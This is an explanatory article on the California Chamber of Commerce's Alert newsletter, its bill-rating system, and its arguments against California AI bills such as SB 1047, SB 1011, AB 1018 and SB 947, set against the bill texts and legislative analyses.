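# CalChamber Alert: the California Chamber of Commerce's newsletter and its case against AI bills

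## What is the CalChamber Alert, and how does it rate bills?

*Alert* is the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's largest lobby for business in general rather than one industry. It covers bills in the California legislature, ballot measures, trade and workplace law, and the Chamber uses it to publish its positions on the bills it cares about most. Roughly twenty of the bills in its July 2026 tables dealt with artificial intelligence or automated decisions. Because the Chamber lobbies on bills that *Alert* covers, the newsletter is first-hand evidence of what the Chamber wanted and argued. The bill text and the legislature's own analyses are better sources for what a bill contained, and they can differ greatly from the Chamber's account.

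The California Chamber of Commerce publishes *Alert* weekly during the legislative session, with exceptions, according to the masthead of the July 17, 2026 issue. That issue, number 21 of volume 52, led with CalChamber's *Chamber Efforts Yield Success on Cost Drivers* (2026), and the next was due two weeks later. The publisher is Jennifer Barrera, the Chamber's president and chief executive. A subscription costs $50, which members pay through their dues, so the newsletter is mostly meant for members. CalChamber's *2025 Major Victories* (2025), a promotional leaflet, puts the membership at close to 13,000 businesses employing a fourth of the state's private workforce, plus nearly 200 affiliated local chambers. Some members are very large, and CalWatchdog's *CalChamber plans another successful year of defeating "job killer" bills* (2015) named Microsoft and Walt Disney among them. The Chamber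 tracks close to 3,000 proposals a year, and the newsletter's tables list fewer than a tenth of that number.

### How a California bill passes or stops

A bill starts in either the Senate (its number begins with SB) or the Assembly (AB). One or more policy committees hear it first. If it would cost the state money, it then goes to that house's appropriations committee. The committee can place it on the suspense file, a list of hundreds of such bills that it later decides on together, and many stop there. Bills that clear committee go to the floor for a vote of the full house. A bill on the floor can also go to the inactive file, where it waits without a vote, often permanently. If it passes, the second house repeats the process, and the first house must agree to any changes the second has made. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. A two-thirds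 vote in each house can override a veto, but CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news outlet, notes that this rarely happens. Sessions last two years, so some bills that stall in the first year come back in the second.

### News, status reports and the vote record

The Chamber's staff write the news articles at the front of the newsletter as advocates, and their descriptions of bills can be imprecise. AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, concerned AI tools in health care. In April 2026 the Chamber described it as a ban on such tools for activity involving professional judgment. On the July 17 front page, the Chamber wrote that the bill "would have banned the use of artificial intelligence tools in health care." In the July status report, it listed oversight requirements for health facilities and a bar on use by unlicensed people. These descriptions would mean different things for a hospital,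 and the one on the front page was the broadest.

The Chamber also wants its members to act on what they read. The July 17 article listed the Cost Drivers still under consideration and the stage each had reached. Cost Drivers are bills that the Chamber opposes and lists as raising costs. The Chamber's website also has a schedule of hearings on its priority bills and tips for effective lobbying.

The status reports are more useful for reference. The July report (CalChamber, 2026) gives each bill's status as of July 2, the start of the summer recess, and a second was scheduled for October, after the governor's deadline to sign or veto. Each entry has a title, a short description, the Chamber's position and the bill's last recorded stage. The Chamber says it lists bills within each subject in order of priority, but the labeled bills mostly come first and most of the others are in order of bill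 number, Assembly before Senate. A bill's place halfway down a list therefore reveals little about its importance to the Chamber. The tables also go out of date quickly. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October 1 Governor Gavin Newsom had signed limits on the use of AI in firing and monitoring workers.

Each autumn the Chamber publishes a record of how legislators voted. CalChamber (2025) announced the 2025 edition in its October status report, noting that the bills it selects have generally appeared in a status report first. In that edition, the 51st, CalChamber (2025) said it chose priority bills on which the votes reflected legislators' attitudes toward private enterprise, fiscal responsibility and the business climate. The record covered 11 bills voted on by the full Senate and 13 by the full Assembly, plus selected committee votes.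 The Chamber cautioned that no vote record can give the whole picture, since many bills die in committee before most members vote on them.

If the Chamber opposed a bill and a legislator was present that day but did not vote, the record counts this as agreement with the Chamber, because a bill needs a majority of all members and an abstention hurts it as much as a "no." SB 295, a bill on pricing algorithms, failed in the 80-member Assembly in September 2025 by 13 votes to 24. More than forty members cast no vote, and the record counts each of them who was present as siding with business. Some may have been, but others may have had doubts of their own or not wanted to vote against a colleague.

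The Chamber uses these votes to rank legislators. CalChamber's *Best Business Votes* (2025) shows that Isaac Bryan, who had written a workplace surveillance bill that the Chamber opposed, voted with the Chamber twice and against it 26 times. The tallies also reach people outside the Chamber's membership. The Business Journal's *CalChamber vote record* (2026) used the 2026 edition to show Fresno-area readers how their legislators had voted, and found that local Republicans had sided with the Chamber almost every time.

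### The scale of positions

The July 2026 status report contains seven main grades of support and opposition. Most of the examples below concern AI or other digital technology.

| Position | Meaning | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The Chamber backs the bill; a few also carry the label Cost Cutter | AB 2298, cybersecurity in school computer-science standards |
| Support If Amended | It would back the bill with changes | SB 872, money for levees and canals |
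| Neutral | It takes no side, often after amendments | AB 2545, a panel on data about AI and the workforce |
| Concerns | It has objections but does not formally oppose | AB 1946, reporting of child sexual abuse material |
| Oppose Unless Amended | It would drop its opposition if the author made stated changes | SB 813, an AI standards and safety commission |
| Oppose | It wants the bill to fail | AB 412, records of copyrighted works used to train AI |
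| Oppose/Cost Driver | It opposes the bill and puts it on its public list of costly bills | SB 947, automated decisions at work |

The Chamber changes its positions on bills during the year, and the report often records why. It moved from Oppose Unless Amended to Neutral on AB 2545 on April 15, once the panel included employer representatives. It changed AB 1979 to "Neutral/Former Cost Driver" after amendments to the bill's oversight and liability provisions.

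The Chamber can add the Cost Driver label to its position on a bill, but many bills it opposes never get the label. SB 813, a priority bill, would have had a state commission develop standards for auditors of AI systems. The Chamber questioned where the commission would find its expertise and how the state's requirements would fit with existing frameworks, but it did not label the bill a Cost Driver.

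### One entry from start to finish: SB 1011

SB 1011, by Senator Jerry McNerney, dealt with software that helps run electricity and gas networks. Labor unions sponsored it, including locals of the Utility Workers Union of America. Its official title was "Energy: Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act." CalChamber's July status report listed it as "Limits Use of Technology by Utilities." CalChamber wrote that the bill "Places significant burdens on utilities' use of automated decision systems" and warned about systems already in wide use, including those for rapid emergency response. Its position was Oppose/Cost Driver 2026, and it listed the bill's status as "Senate Inactive File 5/28/26."

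CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) reproduces the legislature's neutral digest of the February version, which is much longer and includes provisions the Chamber left out. The bill defined an automated decision system as software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion. Utilities would have had to let qualified staff override its output. Before putting a high-risk system into live operation, they would have had to file a safety plan and run the system in a trial mode. If such a system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers, the utility would have had 24 hours to report it and 30 days to explain the cause. Unions and affected workers would have received 180 days' notice of systems that materially changed their jobs, and utilities would have had to exhaust retraining and redeployment before making certain layoffs.

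The Chamber's title leaves out the bill's purposes (safety, oversight and protection of workers) but keeps its effect on the companies. "Technology" is also far broader than the systems the bill covered. The title's verb is fair, though, since the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) analysis opens its digest by saying that the bill "limits" utilities' ability to use these systems.

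The warning about emergency systems also had a basis. The same staff found that the definition of "high-risk" would cover automatic reclosers, which cut power when they sense a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears, and valves that shut off gas after an earthquake. The bill required a human to approve every output of a high-risk system, which defeats the purpose of a device that has to act immediately. It also required 18 months of trial operation, or another period set by regulators, without making clear whether systems already running were exempt. Staff recommended a rewrite.

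McNerney amended the bill on April 22 and again on May 18. The later text, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's page *SB 1011* (2026), no longer regulates automated decision systems and drops the trial period and the 180-day notice. It requires the California Public Utilities Commission to adopt standards by January 1, 2028 for utilities' use of "artificial intelligence models," including human review of high-risk uses, and lets the commission prohibit a model that would harm safe, affordable or reliable service.

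The Chamber still objected, but it changed its argument. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) quotes it as saying the new definition was so broad that it would probably cover outage management and power plant controls that utilities have used for decades. That is a reasonable worry about the wording, although McNerney had taken the definition from existing state law on AI developers. *Alert* did not print this version of the argument. Its July entry, dated more than six weeks after the last amendment, still describes the February bill.

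The status column is accurate but gives little detail. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that the bill went onto the suspense file on May 4, came out on May 14 by 5 votes to 2, and moved to the inactive file on May 28 at McNerney's own request. The official actions give no reason for the request, so they don't show whether the Chamber, the utilities or something else was behind it. The bill never had a floor vote. It died when the legislature adjourned on September 1, which RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026) records as the end of the two-year session.

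### From Job Killers to Cost Drivers

The Cost Driver label replaced an older, blunter one, "Job Killer." The Chamber's tally of Job Killer bills begins in 1997, with 57. Allan Zaremberg, then the Chamber's president, told reporters in 2015 that the list was "the worst of the worst" among the bills it opposed, CalWatchdog reported. The yearly count in CalChamber's *2024 Job Killer List* (2024) peaks at 64 in 1998 and then mostly falls, staying between 18 and 25 from 2020 to 2024.

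On April 2, 2025, the Chamber announced that the Affordability Agenda would replace its list. CalChamber (2025) called this a rebranding and said that more than 93% of the bills on the old list had been halted. Barrera said the Chamber made the change because the 2024 election had shown that affordability was on every Californian's mind, and the Chamber could no longer look only at bills affecting jobs. The new agenda consists of Cost Cutters, which the Chamber supports, and Cost Drivers, which it says raise costs for businesses and consumers. CalChamber's *Affordability Agenda* (2026) also describes Cost Drivers as legislation that will "decimate California's economic and job growth."

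The new test is easier to meet than the old one, since almost any duty placed on a business costs it money, and some of that cost may reach prices. The first batch had 22 Cost Drivers, compared with 18 Job Killers in all of 2024. Barrera attributed the increase to worse bills, and the old list had more than 22 bills in several earlier years, so the numbers don't prove that the Chamber lowered its standard. The new list did give AI more attention. Its first batch included SB 7, on automated decisions in employment, and AB 1018, on impact assessments for automated decision systems more widely.

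A year later the Chamber added five more AI bills at once, under the headline "Costly Anti-AI Bills Added to List." CalChamber's *Affordability Agenda* article of April 2026 lists them as AB 2027 on workplace technology, SB 951 on notice of job cuts caused by technology, AB 1979 and AB 2575 on health care, and SB 1011. Barrera said they took "the wrong approach" to AI and would weaken industries that bring in billions in tax revenue. The list then had 26 bills, and it grew to 31 by July.

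SB 1047, the 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), was never on the Chamber's Job Killer list, although the Chamber opposed it. The only entry under artificial intelligence on the 2024 list is SB 1154, on pricing algorithms. The page keeps bills that lost the tag during the year, with a note of when and why, so SB 1047 would still appear if the Chamber had added it and later removed it. The page also gives a total of 18 Job Killers for 2024, and all 18 are listed if one counts separately the bill and the constitutional amendment that together made up a wealth tax proposal.

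The vote record has a similar gap. That year's edition omits SB 53, the 2025 law requiring large AI developers to adopt protocols against catastrophic risks. It lists AB 1064, on AI systems for children, as a bill the Chamber opposed, but without the Cost Driver label. The Chamber's lists of worst bills omit SB 1047, so they are an incomplete guide to its stance on AI safety.

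## Why did it oppose SB 1047 and later AI safety bills?

CalChamber opposed SB 1047 mainly because the bill put duties on the companies that develop the largest AI models. The Chamber wanted the law to deal with harmful uses of AI and the people responsible for them, and wanted the federal government to set any safety rules for the models themselves. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then, amendments had removed several provisions the Chamber disliked, but it kept criticizing some of those provisions.

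### What SB 1047 required

The bill targeted rare and very large harms, which the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), calls "critical harms." These include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight.

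In the March version, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination." To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later changes by other people. It also had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury. A developer that did not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to put safeguards in place first, write a safety protocol and test the model after training.

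The final version dropped this determination. It required every developer of a covered model to write and follow a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, hire an outside auditor each year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could seek a penalty only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

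| | March 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or similar expected performance | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or large-scale further training of such a model |
| Main duty | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| Shutdown | All copies on devices controlled by "a person" | Only models and copies the developer controls |
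| Cloud providers' checks | Does the customer intend to "deploy" a covered model? | Does the customer intend to "train" one? |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency and a new nine-member board |

The Chamber made its case in *Alert* and in three coalition letters: a March 26 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an August 23 "floor alert" to legislators, and a September 6 veto request. Ronak Daylami, the Chamber's policy advocate on privacy, signed the first and last. She had once been chief consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, which heard SB 1047 in June. The March letter had eight signatories, mostly trade associations. The September letter had fourteen, including the National Venture Capital Association and several local business groups.

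### Is AI safety a federal matter?

In the March letter, which the trade group CCIA (2024) co-signed and published, the coalition said that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that a state law would add to a patchwork of inconsistent rules. It cited President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and work on testing guidelines at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CalChamber's *Floor Alert* added that many of its members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

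Wiener answered the same argument from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress. He wrote in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades, apart from the TikTok ban, and that California had stepped in on data privacy and net neutrality. He also argued that the voluntary commitments supported the case for the bill, because the largest companies had repeatedly promised to test their models and the public should not have to rely on promises that nobody could enforce.

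The bill was less likely to conflict with federal rules than the Chamber suggested. It required developers to consider NIST's guidance, and it did not apply where federal law preempted it. The federal measures were also easy to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the same month the Chamber proposed building on safety standards written under it.

### Did developers have to guarantee safety?

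In its March letter, the coalition said the bill expected developers to certify that a model was safe from "any possibility" of being hazardous, even if someone later removed its protections. It also said that a developer could not judge a model's safety without training it, and could not train it without first judging it safe.

The second claim was wrong. Staff wrote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that a developer only had to decide *whether* it could make the safety determination. They expected most developers to conclude that they could not, and to go ahead with safeguards. But the complaint was partly fair, because it was odd to ask developers to judge the safety of a model that did not yet exist. By June the bill called the determination a "limited duty exemption," and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB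 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument when it proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee also thought that no model of this size should escape the bill's duties, a reason the Chamber would not have shared.

The June analysis also supports the Chamber on a harder problem, fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for copies fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. Staff described this as "guaranteeing the safety" of those copies and doubted that it was possible. By a leaked estimate, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The company said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, so someone could change a model with a tiny fraction of the amount of data used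 to train it.

Wiener's amendments of August 15 then replaced the requirement that the safety protocol give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk with a standard of "reasonable care." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill had expressly said "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, defined "reasonable care" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how both compared with those of similar developers.

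The Chamber described the duty in increasingly strong terms even though Wiener's amendments had weakened it. In the floor alert, eight days after he announced them, it warned of liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses." In the veto request, CalChamber (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees." CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) said the bill would have made developers guarantee that their models "would never result in certain harms." These descriptions don't match the final bill, under which a developer that tested carefully, followed a good protocol and still saw its model misused could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

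The Chamber's best reply came in its floor alert, which asked whether releasing a model is ever reasonable if the developer can't rule out that someone will use it for a biological weapon. The bill implied that release could be reasonable, because it banned only *unreasonable* risks. But it didn't define which risks were unreasonable, and a jury looking back on a mass-casualty attack might have set a strict standard. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was also separate from the duty of care, so a careful developer that had misjudged the risk might arguably have violated the ban. These are good reasons to call the bill uncertain or demanding, but not to say that it required a guarantee.

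At least one company that expected to be covered, Anthropic, found the bill acceptable. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Newsom on August 21 that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." He added that he was not certain of this and found some provisions concerning or ambiguous.

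### Liability for what other people do

The Chamber compared the bill to a law that made engine designers liable for any dangerous car someone built around their engine, even if the engine had no defect. In its veto request, it described this as liability "regardless of culpability."

Under the final text, developers were not automatically liable. The bill excluded harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. For example, Calvin said the original developer would not be liable if a malicious actor could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A fairer version of the analogy would hold the engine maker liable only if its engine had made a real difference to the harm and the maker had been careless about foreseeable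 misuse.

The Chamber was right that developers would have had to consider other people's modifications, since their protocols had to explain how they tested for them. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also reads the bill as holding the original developer responsible for copies that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. The bill's final definition is muddled on this point, because it covers fine-tuned copies that stay under the computing threshold but cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that would leave out the cheaper ones.

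Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that people could already sue AI developers, and that this existing liability was far broader than anything in the bill. That is a fair reply to the claim that SB 1047 created liability for AI, but the bill would have left the existing liability in place and added its own penalties.

### Open models and the shutdown duty

The Chamber argued from March onward that requiring developers to build in a "full shutdown" would stop them from releasing the weights of large models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and some companies release them so that anyone can download and modify the model. The developer then cannot switch off the copies.

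The bill's early wording on shutdowns gave the Chamber grounds for concern. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as covering all copies on devices in the control "of a person," without specifying that the person had to be the developer. In June the Assembly committee limited the duty to shut down copies of a model, modified or not, to those the developer controlled, but it left the words "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener told Lofgren on August 11 that the bill clearly did not require a developer to be able to shut down a model it no longer possessed. Brookings found the June text more ambiguous. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer." In September the Chamber still complained about "kill switches and full shutdown mandates"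 without mentioning the change.

Another worry about open models remained after the amendments. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model had dangerous capabilities, a jury might have decided that releasing its weights was careless. Supporters of the bill saw this as a reason to have the duty, since nobody can recall a model after its release. But researchers and startups that build on free models could have lost access to the best ones. Wiener could truthfully say that the bill put no direct duties on small developers, but this didn't answer the Chamber's point about the models they depend on.

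### Cloud providers and outdated criticism

The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. The provider had to record the customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses, keep the records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. Wiener said the aim was to prevent misuse by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries. The Chamber called the checks intrusive and warned that customers would leave American cloud providers. The checks did reduce customers' privacy, although the bill let providers take steps to avoid collecting personal information they didn't otherwise need.

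The Chamber also objected that providers would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The bill used that word in March, but the Assembly committee's June summary said "train," as does the final text. A provider can more easily judge whether a customer plans a huge training run than what the customer will later do with a finished model. The Chamber still quoted "deploy" in its floor alert, veto request and January 2025 review of the bill.

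*Alert*'s description of the bill was more out of date. In an update for the last week of the session, CalChamber told readers that SB 1047 required a "positive safety determination" before training, carried criminal penalties and created a Frontier Model Division. Amendments had already removed all three. The Chamber knew about at least some of these changes, because it had acknowledged amendments on perjury and the timing of training in its floor alert. It dismissed them as minor and said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

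The Chamber also claimed that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. The bill covered only mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or harms of similar gravity. Phishing could have contributed to such a harm, but an ordinary phishing campaign would not have come close to causing one.

### Does size show risk?

The Chamber had a better argument about which models the bill covered. It said that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small model can be more harmful than a large one, and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message. According to the Senate committee, Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that average performance rises predictably with computing power. The largest models of early 2024 had used only about 10²⁵ operations, so nobody knew what a model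 above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ could do. On this view, the threshold determined who had to test, and the tests would show which models were dangerous. The final bill also required a state agency to update the thresholds every year from 2027.

The argument was awkward for the Chamber because covering small models would have extended the bill, which it already considered too burdensome, to many more businesses. Its view of the danger was also inconsistent. In March it wrote of the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models," but in September it told Newsom that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent." Wiener cited warnings from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, that AI models would soon be able to help create new pathogens, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models.

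In early August, CalChamber reported in *Alert* that Lofgren, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and academic researchers also opposed the bill, which showed that the opposition went well beyond business. Lofgren objected in part that SB 1047 neglected present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Wiener replied by listing other bills on those harms and said that many of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some of them. One was AB 3211, on labeling AI-generated content, which the Chamber was campaigning against in the same end-of-session update.

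### What the Chamber proposed instead

The Chamber calls its alternative a "risk-based" framework. In its January 2025 review, it said the law should require certain best practices, prohibit certain applications and punish bad actors, without regulating the technology's development. It said it was open to a safety framework of this kind, or to voluntary commitments through an executive order or a bill. It also promised to take part in the work of an expert group Newsom had set up on the day of the veto.

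The Chamber's framework leaves unclear how to prevent a mass-casualty attack, which is the hardest case. Punishing a bad actor afterward does little good, and a developer may be the only one able to find a dangerous capability before release. If "best practices" includes testing models for such capabilities, the framework begins to resemble the bill the Chamber opposed. Otherwise, it does little to address the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

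The Chamber also sponsored an AI bill in 2024, AB 2876 by Assemblymember Marc Berman, which Newsom signed. It requires the state's curriculum commission to consider adding AI literacy to the guidelines for teaching mathematics, science and history, and it puts no duties on developers.

### From SB 53 to SB 813

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Wiener's office said the law enacted the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. Late amendments had weakened the bill further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and exempted risk assessments of models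 used only inside a company from public disclosure.

Most of the Chamber's case against SB 1047 doesn't apply to SB 53, which has no general duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no customer checks by cloud providers. SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose and follow practices of their own design, which is close to the "best practices" the Chamber had said it could accept. Two of the objections still apply, because SB 53 is a state law and again uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

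AB 1064, also from 2025, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or posing certain other dangers. The Chamber opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it that October. The complaint about guarantees fits this wording better than it fits the final SB 1047, because a company would have had to rule out a capability, and reasonable care might not have been enough. Legislators took up companion chatbots again in 2026 with AB 2023 and SB 1119.

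By July 2026 the Chamber was asking for changes to at least one AI safety bill instead of rejecting it outright. It took an Oppose Unless Amended position on SB 813, which proposed a state commission on AI standards and auditors. It questioned the commission's expertise and its fit with existing frameworks, concerns that the bill's author could try to answer. The Chamber may have become more willing to bargain, but it may also have found less to oppose in SB 813, which was a different kind of bill, aimed at standards for auditors.

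## Why does it oppose bills on automated decisions and AI at work?

CalChamber opposes these bills mainly because it thinks they would put legal duties on ordinary business software to stop a few harmful uses. It accepts that people should be involved in decisions about workers. At a June 2025 hearing on SB 7, employer representatives agreed there should be "a human in the loop," according to CalChamber's *Bill Limiting Workplace Automation Tech Moves* (2025). They disagreed with the bill's supporters about which software it should cover and how heavy the duties should be.

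### What the bills would require

According to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require testing of automated decision systems (ADS) that make important decisions about employment, education, housing, health care and financial services, and would let people appeal within 30 days. CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), an opposition letter, describes other duties in the July 2025 version. Developers would have to evaluate each system's accuracy and any discriminatory effects and, from 2030, hire outside auditors to check their compliance. Organizations using a system would have to notify people beforehand, explain the decision afterward and let them correct their personal data.

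Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 (2025) and SB 947 (2026) apply only to employers. Under both, an employer can't rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire someone, and a person has to review the case if the employer relied primarily on the system. Newsom vetoed SB 7 but signed SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027.

SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, deals with layoffs. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed would require at least 60 days' written notice when AI or other automation significantly disrupts a workforce. California already requires notice of some mass layoffs, but employers don't have to say whether AI caused them.

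The March 2026 version of AB 2027, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, let employers collect and process worker data only as "strictly necessary" for employment, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2027* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027* (2026) shows that by April Ward had narrowed the bill to a ban on using workers' personal information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace" their jobs. CalChamber said the bill would pose significant barriers to creating or improving workplace technology. This was a reasonable concern, because the bill did not specify how much of a job the software had to automate for the ban to apply. A company that trained a program on its support staff's messages so that it could draft replies might have violated it. But the bill's definition of personal information excluded data that no longer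 identified anyone, so employers could still have used that data to train such tools.

AB 1898, by Assemblymember Nick Schultz, would require employers to tell workers about AI tools used for supervision and workplace decisions before deploying them, and to give workers a list of the tools every year. The California Farm Bureau, which opposed the bill, says in *Numerous Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* that the bill would also let employees sue. According to an analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 1898*, the notice would have to give the tool's purpose and justification, the decisions it might affect, the data it collects, and how long the employer keeps that data.

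### Do the definitions cover ordinary software?

In its AB 1018 letter, the Chamber objected that the bill covered systems that merely "assist" or "facilitate" a decision. It asked whether a business that checks an appointment calendar to schedule an interview, or a medical center that uses software to route calls, would be using an automated decision system. It wanted the bill to cover only systems that fully replace human decisions. That would leave a large gap, because an employer could avoid the law by having a manager approve every recommendation without looking at it. Some of the Chamber's examples are also weak. One is a climate model that suggests ways to reduce emissions, which does not decide whether a particular person gets a job or a loan.

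CalChamber (2025) made the same argument against SB 7, saying its definition would include "even the simplest software used to manage employee schedules." SB 947 has the same definition, which the legislature put into state law in 2024. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an ADS produces a simplified output, such as a score, that assists or replaces human discretion, as in SB 1011. The system must also derive from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, and materially affect people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and other compilations of data, along with tools such as spam filters and antivirus software.

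A program that predicts customer numbers from past sales and recommends who should work when is probably an automated decision system, since hours affect pay. A calendar in which a manager enters shifts by hand is not, because it recommends nothing. Under SB 947, an employer that used the program only for scheduling would not have to notify anyone or review each schedule, but it could not use the program to break employment law, infer a protected trait such as religion or disability, or predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

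A spreadsheet that lists shifts or adds up hours fits the exclusions. One that uses a formula to rank employees by sales, absences and complaints may well be covered, because the ranking is a simplified output and the formula is arguably data analytics. Even then, the employer would have to notify workers only if it relied primarily on the ranking to discipline or fire someone.

Software that scores warehouse workers on speed and errors is an automated decision system (ADS). If managers use the score only for coaching, only the general bans apply. If an employer wants to fire someone primarily because of the score, a person must first corroborate it. If the reviewer can't corroborate the score, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for that decision. If the employer goes ahead with the firing, it must give the worker written notice at the time and, on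 request, a description of the worker's data that the system used.

The Chamber is right that the definition is broad, but under SB 947 an employer's main duties depend on how it uses the software. The Chamber's argument was stronger against SB 7, which would have required an employer to notify workers about a scheduling program that recommended shifts. The term "primarily" is less clear because SB 947 doesn't define it. An employer that considers a low score from the software, two complaints and a manager's opinion may not know whether it has relied primarily on the score.

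### Small employers and the billion-dollar estimate

The Chamber wanted AB 1018 to exempt businesses with 100 or fewer employees. It pointed out that the bill applied even to businesses with no employees, which would have less money for assessments and legal advice. SB 7 and SB 947 have no size threshold either.

The Chamber's most specific cost claim is that SB 7 would cost California employers $524 million to $1.05 billion a year. The estimate comes from Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025), a study for a foundation affiliated with the Chamber. The consultants estimated how many workers would appeal decisions or request data, and how many extra human resources staff employers would need.

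| Task | People counted | Share assumed to act each year | Hours per case | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals over promotions | 3.39 million | 5% | 6–12 | 508–1,016 |
| Appeals over bonuses | 2.38 million | 5% | 6–12 | 358–715 |
| Data requests and corrections | 10.75 million | 2% | 12–24 | 1,290–2,580 |

They then multiplied the total by $242,965, the average pay of an HR manager in California plus 30% for benefits. Data requests account for about 60% of the result.

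The consultants explained their method clearly enough to check, but several of their assumptions are doubtful. They gave no source for the 5% and 2% rates. They assumed that every business with at least 50 employees used an ADS, and they priced all the work at a manager's salary. They also based the number of promotion appeals on people who had received a promotion, although people who had been passed over would have more reason to appeal. On the other hand, leaving smaller businesses out of the promotion and data figures may have made the estimate too low. The time allowed for data requests is more plausible. At the low end, it costs about $1,460 per request, close to the $1,524 average that the consultants cited from a Gartner study.

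The larger problem is that the estimate describes a version of SB 7 that never reached the governor. Later amendments removed the right to appeal and the right to correct errors, and limited data access to cases of discipline, firing and "deactivation" (removal from an app), according to the California Legislature's analysis of the changes. Those amendments eliminated two of the three costs in the estimate and reduced the third. On June 23, 2025, the Chamber had said the June 19 amendments were unlikely to affect the cost. Four days later, it did tell *Alert* readers that the study predated those amendments.

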